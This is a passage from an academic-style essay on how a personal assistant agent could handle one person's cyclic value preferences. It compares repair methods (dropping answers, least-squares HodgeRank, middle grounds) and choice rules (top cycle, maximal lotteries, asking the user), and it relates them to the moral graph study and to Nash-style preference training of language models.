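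Broome answers that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other, Maurice has four options and no cycle; otherwise, he has three options and his preferences are cyclic. This standard allows Frank's distinction between his family and the public, because who can see his location is a good reason to weigh privacy differently, but it rules out the context "when choosing between privacy and recognition", which gives no reason to weigh either value differently.

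Somebody then has to judge which reasons are good, and Broome uses this to argue against moderate Humeanism. Humeans hold that reason cannot criticise what a person prefers, and moderate Humeans accept any preferences that are mutually consistent. But without a rule about which differences count, the demand for consistency excludes nothing, and such a rule is a judgement about what it is reasonable to prefer. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the moderate view on the grounds that standard decision theory assumes the description of a problem already contains everything relevant to the person, and has no standard for judging that description.

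A designer could apply this reply by fixing the list of contexts before Gimli asks any questions. Ajmeri and colleagues define a context by place, company and activity, which rules out a separate context for each pair. The no-cycle assumption therefore still excludes some sets of preferences, and nobody has to judge Frank's reasons. But the definition also rules out Frank's distinction, because most of the people who can see his location are not present. A looser rule would accept a new context if Frank himself gives the difference as a reason and Gimli can describe it without naming the two values being compared. Gimli would then ask about every pair again in the new context, because the new answers could also contain a cycle.

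Examples from Amartya Sen show why we cannot simply forbid contexts that mention the available options. A polite guest takes no apple when one is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine tells her something about him. Both people are sensible, though they violate Sen's contraction condition. Preferences that change with the set of options cannot be drawn as one diagram of arrows between options, as the blogger niplav notes in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*. A set of tuples cannot represent them either unless the context describes what else is available.

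Frank's cycle may have such an explanation. If the marshals offer to follow his location and he stays silent, he has refused protection, and Grace would mind that more than silence when nobody had offered. That may be his only reason for putting security before privacy. Gimli then needs to ask whether Frank, having refused the marshals, would still rather stay silent than post publicly. If not, ranking recognition first, security second and privacy third fits his answers whenever the marshals are available. Otherwise, the cycle remains.

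A statistical model can also let each pair have its own context without making the no-cycle condition empty. In *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, Bower and Balzano assume that people compare two items only on the features that stand out for that pair, so their answers can be intransitive even though a single ranking underlies them. The model is still testable because one set of parameters has to account for every pair, and they prove how many comparisons are enough to learn it. Three answers from Frank would be far too few to test it. The model also treats the underlying ranking as what Frank really prefers. Temkin would dispute this, because on his comparative view the considerations that stand out for a pair may be the right ones for judging it.

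### Dropping answers

If Frank keeps all three answers and gives no reason to split the context, Gimli can drop one of them. Computer scientists call a set of arrows a feedback arc set if removing them leaves no cycle. They usually look for a minimum set, which has the fewest arrows or the lowest total strength.

Finding the smallest set of arrows to remove is the same as finding the ranking that disagrees with the fewest answers. After we remove a minimum set, some ranking fits the remaining arrows. Every removed arrow must contradict that ranking, because otherwise we could put it back without creating a cycle, and the set would not have been minimal. So dropping an answer amounts to reversing it. If Gimli drops security ≻ privacy, the other two answers together put privacy before security, the opposite of what Frank said.

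Sometimes there is only one way to remove every cycle while dropping the fewest answers. In the previous section's record with four values, Frank preferred recognition to privacy and pleasure, privacy to pleasure and security, pleasure to security, and security to recognition. Every cycle includes security ≻ recognition, so removing that one answer is enough, and removing any other single answer is not. If Frank is willing to answer another question, Gimli can start by asking him again about security and recognition, and leave the other five answers alone.

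Dropping any one answer breaks a cycle of only three, so counting the dropped answers gives no reason to prefer one choice over another. In the race, each choice leads Gimli to a different action. Counting therefore fails for the smallest cycle, which is the one Gimli is most likely to meet.

Ties are common in larger records too. niplav wrote a program that changes a diagram into a full ranking by adding and removing as few arrows as possible. For seven options with a cycle through five of them, it found 49 equally good rankings out of 5,040 possible ones. Across all possible diagrams of four options, the average number of equally good rankings was 9.4 out of 24. Many of these ties come from missing comparisons rather than cycles.

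With four values, a program can find a minimum set by trying all 24 rankings and counting the answers that each contradicts. A Rokeach list of 18 values has about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ rankings, which is too many to try. Instead, a program can find and store the best order for each group of values, using the results for groups with one member fewer. A list of 18 has only 262,144 groups, so even a phone could do this.

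The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case when there are many items, but some special cases are easier. *Faster FAST(Feedback Arc Set in Tournaments)* (2009) covers tournaments, which are records with a strict answer for every pair. Its algorithm finds a set of k answers whose removal leaves no cycle in time proportional to a power of n, the number of items, multiplied by 2^O(√k). The difficulty therefore depends mainly on how many answers must be removed. *Tournament Ranking* (2026) describes a restricted class of tournaments for which finding a minimum set takes at most on the order of n⁵ steps, even if the answers have different strengths. Speed matters little for Gimli's four values, where the hard question is which of several equally small sets to choose.

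Database researchers had to remove cycles from context-tagged comparisons long before 2020. *Context-sensitive ranking* (Agrawal, Rantzau and Terzi, 2006) uses preferences of nearly the same form as the tuples. One preference might rank the actress Nicole Kidman above Penélope Cruz in dramas, and another might rank Cruz above Kidman in Spanish dramas. Because the preferences come from independent sources, Agrawal and colleagues expect cycles and contradictions among them. They reconcile the sources democratically, compute orderings in advance, and store a few representative ones, each for a set of contexts. When many sources disagree, a majority gives some reason to overrule one of them, but Frank is a single source with only one answer for each pair, so there is no majority to show which answer to overrule.

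Gimli could ask Frank to compare each pair of values repeatedly and treat his answers as something like votes. Suppose that, in ten comparisons of each pair, Frank chooses privacy over recognition eight times, recognition over security seven times, and security over privacy six times. Subtracting the share of answers against each preference from the share in favour gives strengths of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, a ratio of 3 : 2 : 1. Gimli could then drop the weakest preference, security ≻ privacy, and rank privacy first, recognition second and security third.

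These strengths measure how steadily Frank answers, which may differ from how much he cares. He could waver between security and privacy because both matter greatly to him, and answer steadily about recognition because little is at stake. If Gimli asked him directly how strong each preference is, it would face the same problems with numerical ratings that made pairwise questions attractive.

Dropping the weakest answer in each cycle also doesn't always minimize the total strength of the answers removed. Suppose that in the record with four values, security ≻ recognition has a strength of 3 and every other answer has a strength of 2. A program that dropped a weakest answer from each cycle could remove recognition ≻ privacy and recognition ≻ pleasure, which have a total strength of 4. Removing only security ≻ recognition, with a strength of 3, would also eliminate the cycles.

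Gimli could weaken answers instead of dropping them. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, do this for several stakeholders who contradict one another. In their example, one person would save one adult and four children from an accident rather than two adults, three children and three dogs, and another would do the reverse. The proposed middle ground is that saving the first group is at least as good as saving two adults and three children without the dogs. Every statement in a middle ground must follow from what some stakeholder said and be compatible with each individual statement of the others. The statements must also be consistent with one another and as informative as these conditions allow.

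If we treat Frank's three answers as coming from three people, this definition allows four middle grounds. Three of these each keep two of his answers and drop the other. The fourth weakens each "before" to "at least as important as", which makes all three values equal. Weakening adds the option of a tie but does not determine which of the four to choose. George and Ozaki prove that there may be more than one middle ground, or none.

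### Fitting scores to all the answers

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposes a method, often called HodgeRank, that keeps every answer. It gives each value a score and chooses the scores by least squares, minimising the sum of the squared errors between the score differences and the strengths of the answers.

When every pair has one answer, the scores are easy to calculate. Add the strengths of the answers in a value's favour, subtract those against it, and divide by the number of values. With strengths of 3 for privacy over recognition, 2 for recognition over security and 1 for security over privacy, this gives

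privacy: (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3
recognition: (2 − 3)/3 = −1/3
security: (1 − 2)/3 = −1/3

The table compares the scores with Frank's answers.

| Answer | Strength | Difference between scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy over recognition | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recognition over security | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Security over privacy | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Sum of squares | 14 | 2 | 12 |

The remainder is a pure cycle with the same strength at every step, and it accounts for 12/14 (about 86%) of the squared strength. Jiang and colleagues call this share the cyclicity ratio and use it to judge whether a ranking deserves any trust. The ratio here is clearly too high to trust Frank's ranking.

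Least-squares scores rank privacy first and recognition and security equal, whereas dropping the weakest answer ranks recognition above security. The two repairs disagree because they distribute the error differently. For any set of scores, the differences around the cycle sum to zero, so the errors must add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Least squares penalises large errors heavily, so it spreads the 6 evenly, 2 on each answer. If Gimli instead drops security ≻ privacy and matches the other two answers exactly, privacy scores 5 points above security. Frank had put it 1 point below, so the dropped answer has the whole error of 6.

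Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the errors without squaring them, which makes the result less sensitive to a few extreme answers. This method does not give a unique solution for Frank's cycle. The sum is 6 whether the error is split evenly or falls entirely on one answer, and both solutions are optimal, along with many in between.

Which repair we use can change what Gimli does. With strengths of 2, 5 and 1, dropping the weakest answer still puts privacy first, and Gimli stays silent in the race. Least squares gives scores of 1/3 for privacy, 1 for recognition and −4/3 for security, so recognition comes first and Gimli posts publicly. Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin that limits how much the two methods can disagree. If one method puts a value first and another value last, the other method also ranks the first above the second.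 Beyond that, the two rankings can differ in any way.

Least squares can change a person's ranking even when their answers contain no cycle. Suppose Frank puts privacy before recognition and before security, each with a strength of 1, and recognition before security with a strength of 5. His answers form a ranking with privacy first. But least squares gives privacy a score of 2/3 and recognition 4/3, so recognition ranks first because Frank prefers it to security so strongly. A program that removes cycles by dropping as few answers as possible would leave his answers unchanged. Gimli should therefore check for cycles before it fits any scores.

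HodgeRank has an advantage when the three answers in a cycle are equally strong. Every score is then 0 and the cyclicity ratio is 1, so the program reports a three-way tie, whereas a program that drops an answer would have to choose arbitrarily which one to drop. HodgeRank can also handle records that lack answers for some pairs, and it needs at most about n³ steps for n items, however many cycles the record contains.

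It can also show where a ranking is unreliable. For each pair in a cycle of three, Jiang and colleagues divide the average cyclic strength by the difference between the two scores, and treat the pair's order as unreliable if the ratio's absolute value is above 1. For privacy and recognition, the ratio is 2/1 = 2. Recognition and security have equal scores, so the ranking doesn't order them. When Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, only the pair *Witness* and *October Sky* exceeded the limit, with values of 3.6 and 4.1 in two different cycles.

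But the cyclicity ratio depends on how one measures strength. For the same six films, the ratio was 0.30 when strength meant the share of viewers who rated one film higher than the other minus the share who rated it lower, and 0.77 when strength meant the average difference in stars. Jiang and colleagues also report 1.15 for a measure based on the ratio of the ratings, which must be wrong because the cyclic part of a least-squares fit cannot be larger than the whole.

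### When the person means it

These repairs make sense if the cycle is an accident. But if Frank has noticed the cycle, thought about it and kept it, each repair replaces his view with a different one.

Asking again pressures him to give an answer he does not believe. If he gives in, the new record will look like an ordinary ranking and will not show that he was pressured. Splitting the context attributes to him a distinction he does not make. If he puts security before privacy no matter who can see his location, a record that limits this preference to cases involving his family is false, even though he once gave every comparison in it.

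Dropping the weakest answer reverses one of Frank's preferences and leaves the other two intact. Least squares changes all three. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, it reverses security ≻ privacy, turns recognition ≻ security into a tie, and cuts the strength of privacy ≻ recognition from 3 to 1. Someone who cares about the direction of each answer would probably prefer to lose only one, but someone who cares about the strengths may prefer small changes to all three. Frank's answers don't show which kind of error he minds more, so the designer also has to make this choice unless Gimli asks Frank.

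Jiang and colleagues think cycles can be informative. If the cyclic part is large, they see no reason to think the scores are more informative than the cycle. Common practice is less cautious. According to Singh and Davidov, analysts often deal with large inconsistencies in tables of pairwise comparisons by revising the comparisons or substituting a nearby consistent table.

Singh and Davidov keep the cyclic part and look for the smallest number of three-item cycles that accounts for it. Frank's answers need only one cycle. The scores 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, together with a cycle of strength 2, reproduce all three answers exactly. Gimli could store these four numbers and recover Frank's preference in every pair. But to choose among all three actions, it would need a rule that works without a ranking, such as a lottery or handing the decision back to Frank.

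## Acting while the cycle remains

Suppose Frank has reviewed the cycle in his preferences, kept all three answers and given no reason to split the context. The night race is about to start, and Gimli must stay silent, post publicly or tell the marshals. Gimli needs a choice rule, a procedure that picks an action from a set of comparisons whether or not they form a ranking. Whatever the rule picks, Frank will prefer another of the three actions. Choice rules differ in how much of his answers they use and in their downsides for him.

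### Treating the cycle as a tie

Gimli can treat the values in a cycle as equally important. If Frank also puts privacy, recognition and security before pleasure, Gimli ranks these three together and pleasure below them. The same method turns any complete set of strict comparisons into a ranking with ties. Two values are tied, and so belong to the same group, if a chain of comparisons leads from each to the other. For any two groups, every value in one is preferred to every value in the other, because otherwise chains would run in both directions and the two would be one group. Voting theorists call the highest group the top cycle. When the comparisons contain no cycle, every group has one member and the method gives a ranking without ties.

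In the race, the top cycle contains all three actions, so Gimli may take any of them. The rule doesn't use any of Frank's three answers, which is the only reason it doesn't favour one over the others.

A designer who records the three values as equal discards comparisons that Gimli may still need. Suppose Gimli cannot reach the marshals, so it can only stay silent or post. Frank has said that privacy comes before recognition, so Gimli should stay silent, but the recorded tie would let it post. Gimli should therefore keep the original comparisons and work out the top cycle again each time from the actions available.

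A longer list of actions causes a different problem. Suppose the app also offers a sponsored post, which fewer people see, which passes Frank's location to advertisers, and which shows the street where he lives. It is worse than the ordinary post for recognition, privacy and security alike. But it still gives him some recognition, so he may well prefer it to telling the marshals. His preferences then run

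marshals ≻ silence ≻ ordinary post ≻ sponsored post ≻ marshals

and the top cycle contains all four actions. The rule allows the sponsored post although the ordinary one beats it on every value. Gimli can prevent this by first discarding any action that another available action beats on every value. That leaves the original three, and the rule still cannot choose among them.

### Drawing lots

Gimli could also choose at random, with odds based on the strengths of Frank's answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, the maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. To compare two sets of odds, we draw an action from each, note how strongly Frank prefers one to the other, and average over many draws. A maximal lottery is a set of odds that no other set beats on average.

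Take the strengths from the repairs: 3 for privacy over recognition, 2 for recognition over security and 1 for security over privacy. It is enough to test the odds against each single action, because the result against a mixture is an average of these. If p, r and s are the chances of silence, the public post and telling the marshals, the average margins are

against silence: s − 3r
against the public post: 3p − 2s
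against telling the marshals: 2r − p

None of these may be negative, so p ≤ 2r, 2r ≤ 2s/3 and 2s/3 ≤ p. This chain starts and ends with p, so all its terms are equal, which gives p = 2r and s = 3r. The chances add up to 1, so silence gets 2/6, the post 1/6 and the marshals 3/6. No other odds pass the test. Even odds, for example, lose to silence by an average of 2/3.

Gimli tells the marshals half the time, which is surprising because security wins only the weakest of Frank's comparisons and would rank last if that answer were dropped. In a cycle of three, each action's chance is proportional to the strength of the comparison between the other two. Silence beats the post by a wide margin, so odds that don't lose against silence must give a large share to telling the marshals, the only action that beats silence.

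If Frank's preference for privacy over recognition became ten times as strong, rising from 3 to 30, his chance of staying silent would fall from 33% to 6%, and his chance of telling the marshals would rise to 91%. Caring more about privacy would therefore give him less of it. This makes sense in a game against an opponent who knows the odds, but Frank has no opponent.

The lottery avoids the sponsored post. If that post compares with silence and the marshals just as the ordinary post does, moving its probability to the ordinary post improves any lottery that includes it. However, Halpern and colleagues report that while exact duplicates of an action do not disturb a maximal lottery, near-duplicates can, even when the difference is tiny.

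People draw lots for some moral choices, as in the kidney decisions that Dickerson and colleagues studied. When two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lot is fair because it gives each of them a chance. This reason doesn't apply to Frank's values, because a value such as privacy can't be wronged. A better argument for lots is that each value gets a share over many races. In 60 races, Gimli would on average stay silent 20 times, post 10 times and tell the marshals 30 times. But one public post can show a stranger where Frank runs at night, and staying silent in 20 other races doesn't undo that.

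Drawing lots also gives Frank no reason for Gimli's post except that a random number came out that way. Whichever action is drawn, he will prefer another, so someone could still charge him to swap. Drawing lots therefore seems acceptable for frequent choices with small, reversible effects, but a poor way to decide whether strangers learn where someone is.

### Keeping every ranking

Gimli can also keep all three rankings that come from dropping one of Frank's answers, and choose the action whose largest total shortfall across them is smallest. The table gives the total shortfall of each action, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 as before. It also includes a draw with even odds and the earlier compromise of telling a friend at the finish line, weakened to a utility of 0.4 on each value.

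| Action | Privacy first | Recognition first | Security first | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Post publicly | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tell the marshals | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Draw with even odds | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tell a friend | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Without the last two rows, the rule can't choose between the actions, because they all have the same worst result. The rule becomes useful when the compromise is an option. The compromise isn't the best action by total shortfall under any single ranking, since each ranking has another action that scores 3, but it is the only action that does tolerably well whichever of Frank's answers Gimli sets aside.

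The rule can be too cautious. If the compromise had a utility of only 0.2 on each value, its shortfall would be 4.8 in every column. The rule would still choose it over the three original actions because their worst shortfalls are larger, even though each has an average shortfall of only 4. The result also depends on the size of the weights, which Frank has not specified. To beat the original three, the compromise needs a utility above 1/6 on each value if the weights are 3, 2 and 1, but only above 1/13 if they are 10, 2 and 1.

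The even draw has a smaller expected shortfall in the worst case than any of the three original actions. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) similarly combines random draws with worst cases to compare language models. It uses votes from LMArena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and groups them by the language of the prompt. Its robust lotteries over models have a much better win rate in their worst group than the standard maximal lottery. For Gimli, Frank's three rankings would replace the language groups. But a good expected result is less reassuring in Frank's case than on a leaderboard, because he has to live with the single action that Gimli draws.

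### Asking Frank to choose

Gimli can also show Frank the available actions and let him decide. This works if Frank's cycle is benign in Rabinowicz's sense. Frank may then be content to run in silence tonight, although he would prefer the marshals if he compared only those two. If the cycle is vicious, no action will seem to him worth choosing, so letting him decide won't settle what to do.

Gimli should ask about actions, because Frank has already answered the questions about values. Gimli should also ask before the race, since a runner might not look at his phone for an hour, and an answer that arrives after the finish is useless. If Gimli asks the evening before, an hour's delay does no harm.

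Gimli can store Frank's answer next to the comparisons without changing them. The stored choice applies only to the set of actions Frank saw. Suppose he picks silence from the three actions. If public posting then becomes unavailable, only silence and the marshals remain, and Frank has said that security comes before privacy. Gimli can't assume he would still pick silence, so it should ask again.

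If Frank doesn't answer, Gimli needs a default. Frank's comparisons can't supply one, because choosing a default means choosing among the same three actions. A designer can instead consider which action is easiest to reverse. This favours silence while Gimli waits, because Gimli can break its silence at any time but can't withdraw a location that people have already seen.

Waiting also carries a risk, mostly to Frank's security. If he twists an ankle on a dark stretch of road, silence is the worst of the three actions. Gimli could ask Frank in advance about a narrower context, such as "in a race, not moving for five minutes". Frank may well put security first in that context, with no cycle in his preferences, and Gimli could then tell the marshals without waiting for a reply.

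Nirav Ajmeri, the first author of Elessar, later set out a wider research agenda with De Vos and colleagues in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026). They propose agents that reflect when they repeatedly fail to satisfy both their users' values and the norms around them. The agent would re-examine the order and strength of the value preferences, "querying the principal when necessary", where the principal is the person it acts for. A cycle could trigger the same process, although their examples concern conflicts between values and norms, such as when a person's values conflict with mandatory vaccination.

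Asking Frank respects his authority over his own values better than the other rules do, but Gimli would save him little effort if it asked about every post. If lasting cycles are as rare as the evidence on ordinary options suggests, Gimli would seldom need to ask.

### The moral graph study

In a large study, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) collected comparisons between values in context and found a cycle. They wanted a record of people's values that developers could use to train language models. This record, the moral graph, consists of tuples with a context and two values, much like the 2020 tuples.

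An edge of the graph, however, is an arrow from one value to another, and it means that the second is wiser than the first in that context. A person considers a value wiser if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. The wiser value may clarify what was important about the other or balance it with further concerns. Frank, by contrast, puts privacy before recognition but still wants recognition.

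The values are also more specific than single words. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, as long as it matters to her for more than instrumental reasons, and they write these criteria on a card. Three people who value honesty may have different cards because one attends to the strength of the evidence, another to how a listener could misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to her.

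The researchers recruited 500 Americans who were representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT, which concerned a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply, then asked about personal experiences and role models until it could write a card describing the participant's value. It produced a card for 97% of participants. After merging cards that expressed the same value, the researchers had 85 values.

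Participants compared the values by reading stories that GPT-4 wrote about people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, answering yes, no or "not sure". The graph has an edge wherever a majority agreed, for a total of 100 edges. Half the participants finished the whole process within 15 minutes.

Klingefjord and colleagues then scored the values with PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. Each edge leads from one value to another that participants judged wiser, and a value scores highly if edges lead to it from other high-scoring values. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers included more edges, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

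Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that passing scores along the edges assumes some transitivity, and they think it holds for at least one step. As evidence, they report that 89% of participants, when shown their own value between a wiser and a less wise neighbour, considered its position fair. But transitivity also requires the first neighbour to be wiser than the second, and participants did not compare those two.

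The graph contained one small cycle, and the researchers ignored that cycle's edges when they aggregated the graph. They write that their process "has no answer" for cycles, which they expect to find where a question is really about power and one side must lose. In such cases, they suggest training separate, personalised models or settling the matter by another method, such as voting.

PageRank could have handled the cycle, since web pages often link in circles. Each value in Frank's cycle has only one outgoing edge, so it passes its whole score to the value before it, whether the edge has a strength of 3, 2 or 1. All three values end up with equal scores. PageRank would therefore treat the cycle as a tie, with the same drawbacks as the top cycle.

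Finding only one cycle is weaker evidence of order than it seems, because the graph is so sparse. The 85 values form 3,570 pairs, and 100 edges cover less than 3% of them. If we placed the edges and chose their directions at random, we would expect only about two triangles and, on average, about 0.5 three-value cycles. The real edges probably form more triangles, since GPT-4 grouped related values before it wrote the stories. GPT-4 also chose which moves between values to present as gains in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that its biases may have influenced participants, and if its choices followed a consistent ordering of values, that could have prevented cycles.

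The study also cannot show how often one person's values form a cycle. Each participant judged only three moves, too few to reveal much about their preferences among 85 values. Each edge records a majority's view, so the graph could contain a cycle even if no participant's own values did, as happened with Condorcet's voters. Nor would a graph without cycles show that each participant's values were free of them.

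*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by all three researchers and others, criticises preference orderings more generally. It objects that an ordering can record that someone puts one value before another, but not why, and so cannot distinguish a considered value from an addiction or social pressure. It proposes "thick models of value", which would include people's reasons for their values and how those values support one another. Knowing Frank's reasons could help with his cycle if they showed that he had different situations in mind. But reasons do not guarantee a ranking, since he may have a good reason for each of his three answers. The paper describes these models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

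### Training on preferences that need not be transitive

Developers of language models face cycles on a much larger scale. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns a score for each answer. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

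1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Like Gimli's weights, these scores cannot represent a cycle. If people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. If they instead prefer C to A by 2 to 1, the best the reward model can do is to give all three answers the same score and predict an even split for every pair.

A general preference model avoids this by taking both answers as input and directly estimating how likely people are to prefer one to the other. It can give each answer a position in a plane instead of a score. Suppose three answers lie 120 degrees apart on a circle, and the strength of the preference between two of them is the sine of the angle from one to the other. Each answer is then preferred to the next with a strength of about 0.87, and the three preferences form a cycle.

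Without scores, training needs a different goal. Nash learning from human feedback treats the choice of answers as a game between two versions of the language model. Each version is a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and it wins if people prefer its answer. Training looks for the policy π with the best worst-case chance of winning:

max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

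In the cycle of A, B and C, a policy that always answers A wins only a third of the time against one that always answers C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against any opponent. Halpern and colleagues explain that, for one prompt and a limited set of answers, the best policy is the maximal lottery. With open-ended answers, developers approximate this policy by training the model against versions of itself and adding a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original.

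*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a small model, Gemma 2 2b, which had to name its favourite colour out of red, blue and green. The data were 2,048 comparisons generated from an artificial population of three equal groups whose rankings combined into a cycle. With the standard method, the model learned to name green every time, although the choice of green was arbitrary. With a method from the Nash family, it named each colour about a third of the time.

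The methods also disagreed when there was no cycle. Suppose two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. A majority puts blue first, but red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, because the people who prefer blue still rank red above green. The standard method follows these totals, so the model trained with it learned to answer red. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, the model learned to answer blue. The lottery method gave blue in both cases, so its advantage is not limited to cycles.

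A method that sees only anonymous pairwise comparisons, and not people's utilities, may choose a result that gives people less average utility than they could have had. Halpern and colleagues report that the lottery method's worst-case loss is as small as any such method can guarantee, apart from minor terms. The guarantee still holds with the penalty for moving away from the original model, if we compare the result only with policies that move no further.

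But this guarantee assumes that each person has a utility for every answer and compares answers accordingly, with some random error. The cycles then come entirely from combining people who disagree. If Frank's own cycle is genuine, he has no such utilities, so the guarantee doesn't apply to him. The colour experiment has the same limitation, because every simulated person had a consistent ranking.

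One could apply these methods to Frank by replacing the share of people who prefer an answer with the share of occasions on which he prefers it. The calculation would be the same, but a 50% chance of telling the marshals would reflect how often he changes his mind rather than how many people prefer that answer.

A related approach, described by Halpern and colleagues, would work less well for Frank. It trains several reward models at once, each with a consistent ranking, which together are meant to reproduce the observed shares of preferences. Frank's shares of 80%, 70% and 60% from the previous section fail the test of Regenwetter and colleagues for mixtures of rankings, because 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Any set of consistent reward models would therefore misrepresent at least one of his preferences.

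Maura-Rivero and colleagues also note that an answer can suit a comedy show but not a professional setting. They list this dependence on context as an open problem for their method, though the 2020 tuples already record context.

### Elessar's open case

Elessar left open the case in which one person's values form a cycle within one context. Some later work on agents with values represents them in a form that cannot contain such a cycle. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), each agent stores a weight for every relevant value in each context, and the weights add up to 1. An agent might give health 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times. The weights represent this change of priorities well, but within any one context they always order the values without a cycle.

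In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner found similar records across 57 papers. When these papers include preferences between values, they usually represent them with a partial or total ordering, and occasionally with numerical weights. Morgan and Wyner question whether designers should fix preferences in advance and expect them to stay consistent. They suggest studying how preferences adapt to different situations, which concerns changes between contexts more than cycles within a single context.

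The agenda Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues published in 2026 comes closer, because it allows that people may discover or revise their value preferences by reflecting on them. It sets out six challenges, including how to measure conflicts between values and norms, how fast each should adapt, and when to start reflection. None of the six concerns a cycle that remains after reflection.

The methods for populations treat cycles most completely, and part of their approach also works for one person. A maximal lottery requires only a table of pairwise strengths, so Gimli could already calculate one from Frank's repeated answers. Whether Frank would accept the result would need testing. Researchers could find people whose answers still form a cycle when they are asked repeatedly, show them what each choice rule would do, and ask which rule they would want an assistant to follow. No one was asked this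 in the colour experiments or the moral graph study.
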